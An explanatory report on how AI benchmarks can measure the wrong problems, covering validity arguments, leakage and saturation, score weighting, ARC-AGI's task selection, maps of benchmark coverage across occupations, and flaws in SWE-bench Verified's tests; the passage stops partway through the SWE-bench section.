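# Benchmarks that measure the wrong problems, and how they distort judgements of AI progress

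## What a benchmark score claims, and how the claim can fail

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. A developer runs a model on the tasks, a program or a human grader marks the answers, and the marks are combined into a single score, usually a percentage. Companies publish these scores when they release a model, and most outside judgements of how fast AI is advancing rely on them. A score is informative about an important problem only to the extent that the benchmark's tasks, working conditions and marking resemble that problem.

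Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021), in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, trace benchmarking to 1962, when a company began assessing rival computers on the same prototype tasks to help buyers. In the mid-1980s IBM and DARPA, the US military's research agency, applied the idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors worked on shared data, and a referee scored their programs. Those tests closely resembled the work the programs were meant to do. For example, programs built to transcribe speech were tested on transcribing speech. Many present-day benchmarks have labels such as "reasoning" or "safety", and their tests resemble any particular job much less closely.

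The *target problem* is the real activity or outcome that people believe a score is informative about. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure, and *predictive validity* is the degree to which its scores predict results outside the test. Checking those predictions requires an *outside outcome*, a result observed beyond the benchmark, such as code that a project's maintainers accept or a patient's correct decision.

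### From a score to a claim about work

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric, and the benchmark's makers base their claim on these three parts. In GSM8K, a popular mathematics test, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is whether the final answer exactly matches the key. Readers have to infer from the score how well a model handles the phenomenon, and they usually draw a broader conclusion than that.

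Suppose a model scores 80% on a set of bookkeeping questions, and the owner of a small firm concludes that it can keep the firm's books. The conclusion depends on four steps, which Kane set out in a 2013 theory of test validity:

1. Scoring: the marks reflect the skill in question, so that a "correct" answer is correct and the model did not simply remember it.
2. Generalisation: the model would do about as well on other questions of the same sort.
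3. Extrapolation: success on the questions carries over to the work, where receipts are missing and nobody has typed out the problem.
4. Decision: 80% is good enough for this use, given what the other 20% would cost and who would catch it.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) divides the same path into five steps and stresses Kane's earlier observation that more general conclusions need more evidence. Concluding that a model can answer questions like those in the benchmark takes rather little evidence, but concluding that it can do bookkeeping takes a great deal, and a percentage on its own provides almost none of it.

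Few people have put a set of scores through all four steps. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a price index for AI services, did so with the benchmarks behind its own index, and the results were uneven. Scoring failed: six of the nine reference benchmarks that allowed a test worked differently depending on a model's release year, a pattern one would expect if newer models had met the questions in training. Generalisation remained unestablished. Extrapolation passed, partly because estimated capability rose with release date across 757 models. That half of the evidence is weak, since scores would also climb with release date if newer models had merely seen more of the tests. (The other half, agreement with two external criteria, does not have this problem to the same degree.)

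A claim may still fail even if each step behind it passes separately. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, describes a legal research case in which a benchmark result and a study of AI in use are each sound, but neither supports the other. This could happen if, for example, the benchmark and the study concerned different systems.

### Three kinds of mismatch

A benchmark most clearly measures the wrong problem when nobody needs its tasks done. For about twenty years, machine-learning researchers compared algorithms on standard datasets that included measurements of iris flowers and descriptions of mushrooms. Wagstaff (2012), in *Machine Learning that Matters*, asked whether botanists or mycologists wanted classifiers for these, and could see no effect of this work on either science.

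A benchmark built from real tasks can also leave out the conditions people normally work under. AIME, an American mathematics competition, forbids calculators, so its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a score on such questions would not predict performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle. SWE-bench Verified, which consists of bugs from real software projects, leaves out the maintainers who would have to approve a fix. Such omissions can make a task easier than it is in practice, or occasionally harder, as when there is no colleague to ask.

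The claim can also fail because of how answers are marked. A user may reject a report that meets every item on a *rubric* (a written list of criteria for grading a piece of work), or accept an answer that an automatic checker rejects because of its format. Even if the marking is fair, the pass mark may be wrong. In Wagstaff's example, 80% accuracy might be enough for sorting irises, but someone about to eat a mushroom would want 99% or more. GDPval, a test built from paid office work, partly addresses these problems by having professionals compare the AI's work with a human expert's.

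A benchmark can also measure a different quality from the one it claims to measure, which is harder to notice. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a test of social bias, was closer to the rankings on reasoning tests than to those on other bias tests, which suggests that BBQ accuracy may largely measure reasoning. This matters because companies often report no other bias result for new commercial models. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that there is no validated bias test to compare against, so a low correlation between two bias tests cannot show which one is at fault, or whether they just define bias differently.

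A separate problem is that a well-chosen test can become unreliable. The best-known cause is leakage, in which test questions or close relatives of them end up in a model's training data. When other researchers wrote new questions in the style of GSM8K, models did markedly worse on them, which Bean and colleagues take as a likely sign of leakage. Test developers respond with *held-out tasks*, which they keep private so that nobody can train on or tune to them. Held-out tasks also become less reliable with repeated use. Before 2025 the organisers of one puzzle contest used the same 100 hidden tasks in four successive competitions. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) estimate in *ARC-AGI-2* that entrants received about 10,000 scores on those tasks, each of which revealed a little about them.

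A benchmark is *saturated* when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates systems. GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, is saturated. The results table in OpenAI's September 2026 release page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists scores for six models, all between 92.6% and 96.0%.

Wrong answer keys do damage in the opposite direction. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts re-graded six physics benchmarks and found flaws in every one, including incorrect reference solutions and ambiguous questions. The published scores had substantially understated what the models could do. (The size of the correction is somewhat uncertain, because on four of the six the auditors dropped the faulty questions, so the scores before and after cover different sets.)

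Leakage can be fixed with new questions, saturation with harder ones, and bad answer keys by correcting them, without other changes to the test. None of these repairs fixes a mismatch between what the test measures and what its score is taken to show. For example, a new and carefully checked set of iris measurements would still only test how well a model sorts irises.

### The score as a weighted average

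Most benchmark scores are averages, and a little arithmetic shows where the mismatches enter. If a test contains several kinds of task, then

score = sum of (weight × success rate),

where the weight of each kind is its share of the test and the weights add up to 1.

In an invented economy, people do two kinds of work, coding and office tasks. Between one model and its successor, success rises from 50% to 90% on coding tasks and from 25% to 30% on office tasks. One evaluator uses a test that is 80% coding. Another weights the same success rates by the hours people spend on each kind of work, and coding takes up 10% of those hours.

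| Weighting | Old model | New model | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test: 80% coding, 20% office tasks | 45 | 78 | 33 |
| Hours worked: 10% coding, 90% office tasks | 27.5 | 36 | 8.5 |

The two evaluators have the same two models and the same success rates. One reports almost four times as much progress as the other, though neither has made an error.

The coding-heavy test can just as easily understate progress. If the gains were swapped, so that coding improved by 5 points and office tasks by 40, the test would rise by 12 points and the hours-weighted figure by 36.5.

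Few benchmark makers choose weights this deliberately. When every question counts equally, the weight of a kind of work is the number of questions somebody managed to collect about it. Weights based on something other than hours worked can also be right. Someone worried about a rare but dangerous ability would put nearly all the weight on it, however few hours anyone spends on it.

Reweighting also has a limit, which a second line of algebra makes clear. Write *w* for the weight of each kind of task on the test and *s* for the success rate there. Write *v* for the weight it deserves given the target problem, and *t* for the success rate under real conditions, judged as a user would judge it. Then

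score − true value = sum of (*w* − *v*) × *s* + sum of *v* × (*s* − *t*).

The first sum is the error from the choice of tasks. Iris sorting, for example, has a positive *w* and a *v* of about zero. The second sum is the error from missing working conditions and from marking, and better weights do not reduce it. If the test leaves out a kind of work, that work's *w* is zero and its *s* is unmeasured, so reweighting the existing scores cannot reveal how well a system does it. It therefore makes sense to check *coverage*, the share of a target problem's tasks, skills or conditions that a benchmark includes, before debating weights.

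### How tests steer development

Laboratories optimise what they measure, so the weights in a test also influence what they work on. In the invented case above, each point of improvement in coding raises the test score by 0.8 points, while each point in office work raises it by 0.2. Weighted by hours, the same improvements would add 0.1 and 0.9 points. A sensible team competing on the test will therefore work on coding. The resulting coding gains are real, but the benchmark has helped cause the uneven progress it measures.

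Raji and colleagues give several historical cases of benchmarks steering research. In the 1960s, chess drew AI researchers towards deep tree search, which won games, and away from other problems and methods. ImageNet, a vast collection of labelled photographs, made the deep-learning movement possible. Sometimes a sponsor wants this effect. The US government spent over $6.5 million between 1993 and 1998 on a face-recognition challenge because the Department of Defense wanted the technology. Steering is therefore not a reason to reject benchmarks in general, but it makes a bad one more harmful, because the error affects the systems themselves as well as people's opinions of them. The physics audit gives a small example when it warns that training towards a flawed answer key could penalise correct reasoning.

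### Criticism from 2012 to the review of 445 benchmarks

Wagstaff backed the complaint about irises and mushrooms with a count of papers from the 2011 International Conference on Machine Learning. Of 152 papers, 148 contained experiments. Of those 148, 55 used datasets from an archive at the University of California, Irvine, 34 used only that archive, artificial data or both, and one interpreted its results in the terms of the field the data came from. Wagstaff proposed that researchers report dollars saved, lives preserved or effort reduced, and set six "impact challenges", including a 50% reduction in computer break-ins and a legal decision that relies on a machine-learning analysis. The proposal is a good corrective but hard to use day to day, because such outcomes take years to appear and depend on much besides the algorithm, and a developer choosing between two versions of a model needs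 an answer sooner.

Nine years later Raji and colleagues examined two of the most prestigious datasets, ImageNet and GLUE, a suite of English-language tasks whose creators presented it as a test of general language understanding. GLUE's creators gathered 30 proposed tasks through an informal survey of colleagues, then filtered them by practical considerations, including licences, awkward formats and whether existing systems left enough room for improvement. Raji and colleagues call such collections samples of convenience and conclude that no dataset can represent general ability. They recommend using benchmarks to test concrete, well-scoped tasks and other methods, such as audits and error analysis, to address broader questions.

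Their position paper establishes how people picked the tasks and makes a strong case that the labels overstate what the tasks measure. It does not test whether scores on those tasks predict anything beyond them, and they might, because even a haphazard sample can be informative.

Bean and colleagues, a team of 42 according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025), supplied the count across the field that was still missing. They started with 46,114 papers from the proceedings of six leading conferences, covering 2018 to 2024 for machine learning and 2020 to 2024 for language processing. A keyword search narrowed these to 2,189. A language model screened out those that clearly did not qualify, leaving 522, and 29 expert reviewers read these and kept 445. A reviewer then completed a 21-item questionnaire on each paper, covering what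 the benchmark was for, where its tasks came from, how it scored them and how its makers defended it.

| Practice | Share of the 445 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Makers define the phenomenon they measure | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Uses constructed tasks, at least in part | 40.7% |
| Reuses data from existing benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Takes its items only from readily accessible datasets | 12.3% (a further 27.0% in part) |
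| Scores by exact match, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Makers compare results with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Makers offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Makers compare the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |

Of the definitions that existed, 47.8% concerned contested notions such as "harmlessness". This fits Desai and colleagues' finding that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently.

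Two of the review's figures are the most relevant to whether scores carry over to work. Fewer than one benchmark in ten used a complete real task, and about two thirds of the papers made no comparison with anything more realistic. But the review counts practices, and a test can be good even if its paper doesn't justify it. When Bean and colleagues applied their checklist to GSM8K, they judged it a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics despite leakage and the lack of an error analysis. Their doubt was about readers who extend the result from "math problems" to "logical reasoning".

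The review has its own weaknesses. Most papers had a single main reviewer, and when two people independently read the same 46 papers, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, including some the public hears about most. In *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, Bean repeats an academic reviewer's remark that the review's eight recommendations amount to well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper.

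### ARC-AGI and the score that starts at zero

GLUE was meant to include tasks that left room for improvement. Benchmark makers often want this, because a test that current models already pass is of little use for ranking the next ones. But keeping only the tasks that current models fail can make progress look larger than it is. Suppose today's best model solves 70 of a pool of 100 tasks, and a benchmark maker keeps the 30 it failed. The model scores zero on the new benchmark, although it can do most of the pool. If next year's model solves the same 70 tasks and half of the other 30, the top benchmark score rises from 0 to 50%, while ability across the pool rises from 70% to 85%.

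*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a collection of very hard academic questions, openly filtered its questions by testing them on existing models. A question with an exact answer was included only if every model tested got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if at most one model got it right. Initial scores were low because of this selection.

ARC-AGI, a milder case, is a series of puzzles on coloured grids that François Chollet introduced in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, before and after an unstated rule is applied, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or specialist knowledge, and are meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. For the second edition, ARC-AGI-2, the organisation behind the puzzles, ARC Prize (2025), removed every evaluation task that contestants' programs had solved in 2020, and designed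 new ones around weaknesses it had observed in AI reasoning systems. It also required that at least two people had solved each evaluation task within two attempts.

When ARC-AGI-2 launched in March 2025, ARC Prize reported estimated scores of about 4% for a preview of OpenAI's o3 model and about 1% for OpenAI's o1-pro. The winner of its previous contest scored 3%, and models without a reasoning stage scored zero. The average human participant scored 60%. Chollet and colleagues generally treat anything under 5% as noise, so the AI scores were effectively zero. These low scores reflect the choice of puzzles at least as much as the state of AI at the time, since the same o3 preview had scored 75.7% on the first edition.

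Eighteen months later, OpenAI's own table listed GPT-6 Astra at 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2 and the four other models with scores at between 89.2% and 92.5%. The rise is informative because the official evaluation tasks are held out, and systems that had failed nearly all such puzzles came to solve nearly all of them. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the third edition, interprets the progress as evidence that models had become good at reasoning.

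The same paper also questions how they got there. A developer can have a model invent millions of puzzles of this type, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning, until very little in a hidden puzzle is new. The Foundation believes that something like this happened to the first two editions, intentionally or not. The only evidence it has published is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' private numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. This shows that the model was familiar with the format, but not how much of the rise in scores came from training on similar puzzles.

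Whatever the cause, the rise from 3% to 95% does not measure how much general ability improved. The makers had removed tasks that machines could already solve by brute search and tasks that people could not solve. The remaining tasks covered a fairly narrow range of difficulty, so scores rise steeply as models improve through that range. A score of 95% also does not mean a model will do as well on other work. In OpenAI's table, GPT-6 Astra scores 41.4% on AutomationBench, one of the tests OpenAI lists under professional work.

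The third edition has repeated the pattern faster. It replaces static puzzles with small interactive games that come without instructions, and in March 2026 the leading systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 Astra scored 62.7% with one *harness* (the software that supplies a model's tools, memory and instructions during a test) and 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own memory features. In 2025, ARC Prize had written that artificial general intelligence would have arrived once nobody could find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. It called the new result a major milestone but declined to call the model generally intelligent because, it said, the games are closed-ended and tightly bounded in a way the real world is not. It is now looking for more tasks that machines fail.

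## Which work and which uses the benchmarks cover

The test that gave coding 80% of its weight was a made-up example. In 2026, three teams tried to find the real weights by matching published benchmarks to the work people do. There was too much material to read by hand, so each team had a language model do most of the matching, and the results depend partly on how well it did this.

### Sorting agent benchmarks by occupation

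In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) made two lists from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations and their tasks and activities. The first divides work into 23 domains, or job families, such as management and law, then into occupations, and then into tasks such as preparing journal entries. The second lists 41 skills, meaning activities such as "getting information", grouped into information input, mental processes, work output and interacting with others.

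They then collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, systems that carry out a task through a series of actions, for example in a web browser. These benchmarks contain 72,342 tasks, many of them very similar. To save computing costs, the team drew tasks from the larger benchmarks in batches of five and stopped once new batches added almost no new kinds of work. This left 10,288 tasks. They gave GPT-5 the instructions for each task and the two lists, and had it pick every entry that applied. More than three quarters of the tasks fell under several domains.

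Computing and mathematics had far more examples than any other domain, mainly because of programming tasks, though it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. *Toward agent benchmarks that reflect human work*, a summary of the study, reports 8,622 examples in this domain. That is 84% of the sampled tasks, or 45% of the study's total of 19,179 examples, which seems to count a task once for every domain it falls under.

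Much of the remaining employment is physical work that a computer agent could not do. To separate it out, the team had another model label each occupation's tasks as digital or physical. Several domains were mostly digital but nearly absent from the benchmarks.

| Domain | Digital share of its work | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |
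| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |

Weighting by total pay instead of the number of workers does not help, because management accounts for a disproportionate share of pay.

Benchmarks cover skills unevenly too. Their tasks mostly involve getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when each job is weighted by how important the activity is to it. Very few tasks involve interacting with others, which is part of most jobs.

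Together the benchmarks cover 85.4% of the skills and 56.5% of the domains, counting a skill or domain as covered if even one task involves it. A benchmark with many tasks can still cover few domains. WebShop, a test of online shopping, has 12,251 tasks and covers 8.7% of the domains, while GDPval covers 47.8% with the 220 tasks the team examined.

Wang and colleagues had two people review 90 examples to check the mapping, and report that the people and the model agreed about 90% of the time. An appendix describes a different check, in which three graduate students reviewed 20 examples per benchmark and agreed with the model 92% of the time on domains and 93% on skills. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though the results are close. Some of the disagreements have no right answer. For instance, building a music recommendation system could count as media work or as computing.

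The shares also depend on how tasks were sampled. Most large benchmarks contributed about 300 tasks each, so WebShop counts for roughly as much as SWE-bench. This prevents the largest benchmarks from dominating the shares, but it does not reflect how much attention each score receives. Weighting benchmarks by how often companies quote them would probably make code's share even larger.

### Counting the tasks that benchmarks reach

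Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy*, published in October 2026, shows which parts of the labour market the benchmarks cover. Mercor has a commercial interest in the findings, because it sells expert-made data to AI developers and could be paid to fill any gap on the map. Its *Off-the-shelf data* advertises ready-made datasets for training models, and Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reports that Mercor's clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic.

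Mercor selected 29 benchmarks whose tasks resemble real business work and require a model to do something rather than answer questions or give advice. It left out saturated benchmarks and those with fewer than 25 public tasks, though it exempted its own APEX benchmarks from the 25-task minimum. It also capped the number of benchmarks per job family, because software and research tasks dominate popular benchmarks. A language model then tagged each test item with every O*NET task that the item matched. Mercor counted an O*NET task as covered if at least five items matched it.

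By this rule, the benchmarks cover 924 of 18,797 tasks, or 4.9%. An occupation counts as covered if at least one of its tasks is, and 208 of 923 occupations qualify. Six of the 22 job families have no covered occupations.

| Job family | Occupations with at least one covered task |
|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 |
| Legal | 5 of 7 |
| Business and financial | 33 of 48 |
| Management | 21 of 56 |
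| Sales | 6 of 22 |
| Education and library | 9 of 62 |
| Healthcare practitioners | 12 of 89 |

Law looks well covered here, although Wang and colleagues found that it received 0.3% of examples. Both results can be true because Mercor counts a task as covered if at least five items match it, and an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks is. A few dozen well-spread legal items could therefore produce Mercor's figure while remaining a tiny share of all test items. Mercor's cap on benchmarks per job family also leaves fewer software tests in its collection. Mercor's count is useful for checking whether any evidence exists about legal work, while the share of examples is more relevant to how much legal work contributes to the overall impression of AI progress.

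Mercor claims that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks with little or no benchmark coverage. It combined its map with another team's estimates of how long workers spend on each task, which also came from a language model. Humans checked the tagging only for the APEX benchmarks. Mercor acknowledges that an incomplete list of benchmarks makes coverage look too low, by an amount that is hard to bound, and calls the results provisional. Leaving out saturated tests may lower measured coverage further, since those tests tend to cover work that models already do well. The 90% also includes the hours of people such as cooks and roofers, whose work a test run on a computer could hardly cover. The figure is best taken as a rough sign that most work is untested, and it is little help in estimating how much office work is untested.

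### Technical and organisational difficulty

Both maps treat a job as a list of tasks. Barres, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *Harder Than the Task*, argue that this misses much of what makes work in an organisation hard. (Two of the four authors work at Mercor and two at Copenhagen Business School.)

In one example, two companies have merged and a human resources employee must determine the official service date for a group of staff. The calculation may be trivial, but the answer could depend on a handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, a benefits administrator and some former employees. Some sources may conflict, some information may be confidential, and because a deadline is approaching, it matters whom the employee contacts first.

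Barres and colleagues distinguish technical difficulty from organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is how hard the calculation is once a worker has the objective, the information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty comes from having to obtain these from other people or activities. A task can have a lot of one and little of the other. Solving a complex engineering problem from a complete specification is technically hard but organisationally easy. Giving a patient a routine dose of medication is technically easy, but a nurse cannot do it until a physician has ordered it and a pharmacist has checked it.

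To see how often such conditions appear, the team collected 522 prominent benchmarks from two public indices, from papers that leading conferences had singled out, and from the documents AI companies publish with new models. Claude Opus 5.5 read the paper or web page for each benchmark and looked for six organisational conditions. It recorded whether the text only mentioned a condition, claimed that the benchmark contained it, or reported a separate result for it.

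| Condition | What it means in practice | Benchmarks that claim it |
|---|---|---|
| Information structure | Other people hold the facts, or sources conflict | 66 (13%) |
| Environmental dynamism | Circumstances change during the task | 45 (9%) |
| Incentive structure | Others want something different, or actions bring rewards and penalties | 44 (8%) |
| Temporal structure | There are deadlines, waits or a required order | 34 (7%) |
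| Authority structure | Someone has the right to decide or approve | 27 (5%) |
| Task interdependence | The work depends on what others are doing | 19 (4%) |
| At least one of the six | | 118 (23%) |

The text mentioned at least one condition for 60% of the benchmarks but reported a separate result for only 16%. Benchmark makers therefore often know about these conditions but don't build them into the tasks. Tests that do include a condition tend to use a simple version of it. The 66 tests with scattered or conflicting information most often use a set of documents that disagree, and colleagues hold the missing knowledge in only four.

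GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, consist of paid professional work, but neither claims to cover any of the six. In both, the AI works alone with the materials supplied at the start. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports excluding projects that required direct interaction with a client.

The count has two weaknesses. First, the model had to support each label with an exact quotation from the text, but the reported reliability check was only a second run by the same model on 40 benchmarks. The two runs agreed on 94% of claims, which shows that the model was consistent but not that a person would agree with its labels. Second, the model was given only descriptions of the benchmarks, so the count would miss a test whose tasks require a manager's approval if its paper never said so.

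How work is divided between an agent and a customer can change scores substantially, at least in the customer-service test τ²-bench (Barres et al.). When the agent had to guide a simulated customer through some of the steps instead of doing them all itself, success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini. Both models are now old, and a language model played the customer, so the drop may differ for current systems working with real people.

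Coverage is improving. Only one of the 49 benchmarks from before 2023 claims any of the six conditions, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Part of the rise comes from the indices, which have recently favoured tests of agents.

### What people ask chatbots to do

Occupational data leave out what people do with AI outside work. In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, several of them at OpenAI, used automated classifiers to sort a sample of messages from consumer accounts. By June 2025, 73% of messages were unrelated to paid work. Nearly 80% of conversations fell under practical guidance, writing or seeking information. Practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, accounted for about 29%, and computer programming for 4.2%.

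Anthropic's Economic Index report of September 2025 shows a very different pattern of use for the company's own model, Claude. Computing and mathematical tasks made up 36% of conversations in the chat application and 44% of traffic from businesses and developers who connect their own software to the model. Both studies are more than a year old, and habits may have changed, but they differ enough to show that there is no single pattern of AI use for a benchmark to match. Computing's 45% share of Wang and colleagues' examples is close to the 44% in Anthropic's business and developer traffic, and about ten times the programming share among ordinary ChatGPT users.

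Neither map of the labour market covers much everyday advice. O*NET has no occupation for someone who wants help with a rash or a quarrel with a landlord, and Mercor deliberately excluded tests in which a model advises a user. The maps therefore cannot show that nobody tests advice, and many benchmarks do include factual or medical questions. But those questions usually don't involve a person who leaves out an important detail and has to be asked for it. Barres and colleagues found that such a person was the main source of missing information in only 16 of the 522 prominent benchmarks.

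Dealing with other people at work gets even less attention. In three of the 522, conflicting interests come mainly from a negotiating partner, and in another three, time pressure comes mainly from waiting for somebody else. Only two involve tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and cannot easily put into words. Managing combines several of these abilities, because a manager has to decide who does what, settle conflicting claims and give or withhold approval. High scores on current benchmarks and low scores in the past are both weak evidence about whether an AI system could manage people.

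### Whether convenience explains the gaps

Wang and colleagues attribute the skew to "methodological convenience", an interpretation they did not test. In their view, benchmark makers favour work that they can describe in a short instruction and check automatically.

Programming fits the explanation well because a project's existing software tests can mark a bug fix, whereas no answer key shows whether a manager handled a dispute properly. Barres and colleagues describe a related problem with adding coworkers to a test. Performance is harder to measure reliably and fairly if other actors can change the situation during a task, and it is an open question whether simulated people are a valid substitute for real ones. Bean and colleagues' review found heavy use of exact matching, which is also consistent with a preference for easy marking.

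Market size also seems to matter. In Mercor's data, among tasks equally exposed to AI, those in occupations with a larger total wage bill were more likely to be covered. For example, the benchmarks cover lawyers' AI-exposed tasks heavily but barely cover those of legal secretaries and court clerks. Convenience alone would not predict this, since a completed form is presumably easier to check than a legal argument. But market size does not explain why the benchmarks include so few management examples. Mercor also chose its benchmarks partly for their economic value, which could have produced some of the correlation.

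Convenience also cannot fully explain why the organisational tests that do exist get so little attention. Barres and colleagues assembled a second sample of 523 conference benchmarks whose titles and abstracts suggested an organisational setting or a game. Of these, 77% claimed at least one of the six conditions, compared with 23% of the prominent ones. Researchers evidently can build such tests, but few of them reach the public indices or the companies' release documents. (Many are games with little resemblance to a workplace. Of the 135 that were only games, two included any authority structure.)

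Testing properly whether convenience explains the coverage would require rating how easily a program could mark each task in the occupational database, then comparing coverage among tasks with similar pay and exposure to AI. Without such a study, it is reasonable to treat convenience as one cause among several. It is probably a large cause for programming, but less clearly so for the differences between other kinds of office work.

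### How much the skew matters

One possible defence of current benchmarks is that coding ability transfers to other work. People use software in almost every kind of office work, and an agent that writes good code can also clean a spreadsheet or automate a report. Wang and colleagues accept that progress in software could speed up other fields. If coding ability transferred fully, it would hardly matter which tasks the benchmarks covered.

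Their own analysis of recorded agent runs suggests that transfer from coding to other work is incomplete. Agents did best on self-contained activities and had more trouble finding information and coordinating with others, particularly on simpler tasks. This evidence is fairly weak because different benchmarks tested different agents, which may explain some of the gap. τ²-bench provides more direct evidence, since the same models did worse once another party was involved. Even for work done alone, the extent of transfer is unclear because scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are so far apart. Transfer is plausible for digital tasks that one worker can finish without help, but a coding score is much weaker evidence of how well an agent will do work that depends on other people.

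Employment share is also a poor measure of importance on its own. *AI Agents for Human Work*, the project website for Wang and colleagues' study, states that 92.4% of human employment lies outside programming. That is true, but the figure includes a great deal of physical work, which nobody should expect a test of computer agents to cover in proportion. Someone who wants to know whether AI could speed up AI research also has good reason to give coding far more weight than its 7.6% share of employment. The objection is much weaker for management, which is mostly digital and well paid. It would deserve more than its 1.4% of examples whether the weights came from headcount, pay or computer use.

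Errors in the automated mapping matter more for small shares than for large ones. If 5% of the 8,622 computing labels really belonged to management, computing would fall only from 45% of the total to about 43%, but management would rise from roughly 270 examples to 700, or from 1.4% to about 3.6%. An error of this size is possible, since human reviewers disagreed with the model on roughly one label in ten. The finding that computing dominates is therefore safe, but the exact figures for management and law are not, and differences of a percentage point are too small to rank neglected domains by.

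O\*NET's list of tasks is itself incomplete. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O\*NET Database* describes a Stanford working paper of October 2026 in which researchers compiled task lists from workers' accounts of their daily duties. Across six occupations, they found 79 tasks that O\*NET does not include. Benchmarks that covered every O\*NET task in those occupations would still miss these 79.

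## Software repair: passing tests and getting code accepted

Benchmarks cover programming more heavily than any other kind of work, and the best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, uses complete tasks from real projects. Its scores still overstated how much AI helps programmers, partly because of how the benchmark marks answers and partly because a lot has to happen between writing code and releasing it.

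### From a bug report to a score

Many open-source projects keep their code on GitHub, a website where anyone can report a bug by opening an issue. Someone who has written a fix submits it as a pull request. The project's maintainers, who are responsible for its code, then either ask for changes or merge the fix into the official version. A pull request often includes tests, which are small programs that check how the repaired code behaves.

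In 2023, researchers built the original SWE-bench from issues that people had already resolved in 12 projects written in Python. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains the procedure:

1. The model receives the text of an issue and the project's code from just before the fix.
2. It explores the code, edits files and hands in a set of changes, or patch.
3. The evaluator runs two groups of tests that the model has not seen. Tests in the first group come from the human fix. They fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. Tests in the second group pass on the old code and should still pass, which shows that the patch has not broken something else.
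4. The patch counts as correct only if every test passes.

The first group of tests is the weak point, because the human developer wrote them to check one particular fix. In one task, a user of scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, reported that a function ignored one of its settings. After a discussion, the developers decided to add a warning that the setting would be removed, and their test checks the warning's exact wording. A model that has read only the original complaint has almost no chance of passing.

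To remove such tasks, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 tasks from the benchmark. Three developers rated each task, and OpenAI discarded the 68.3% in which at least one of them reported a serious flaw. In August 2024 it published 500 of the remaining tasks as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 33.2% of the new set, compared with 16% of the original. The new set contained a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that many of the discarded tasks were nearly impossible.

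The benchmark quickly became popular. Its tasks used bugs that real users had reported, whereas many older coding tests posed self-contained puzzles. It was also cheap to run because, as the research organisation METR (2025) pointed out, automatic tests are fast and reusable and need no human reviewer. (METR measures what AI systems can do.) OpenAI used the benchmark to help judge whether its models were becoming dangerously autonomous, and companies routinely quoted their scores on it when releasing models.

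SWE-bench Verified covers only a small part of software work. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that the original reviewers expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes, and another 52% less than an hour. They expected only three of the 500 to take more than four hours. About 87% are bug fixes and 9% are requests for new features. Nearly half come from a single project, the web framework Django, and half date from 2020 or earlier. The tasks rarely require designing a system or working out what a vague request means.

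Brand and Denain thought a very high score would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects on their own. That is a much narrower claim than "AI can do software engineering", and later evidence casts some doubt even on it.

### Why OpenAI abandoned two coding benchmarks

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months before. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

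In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix did not need. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name not mentioned in the issue, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that were not in the task description. For example, one developer had fixed three bugs in a single pull request. The task description mentioned only one of them, but the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% had assorted problems.

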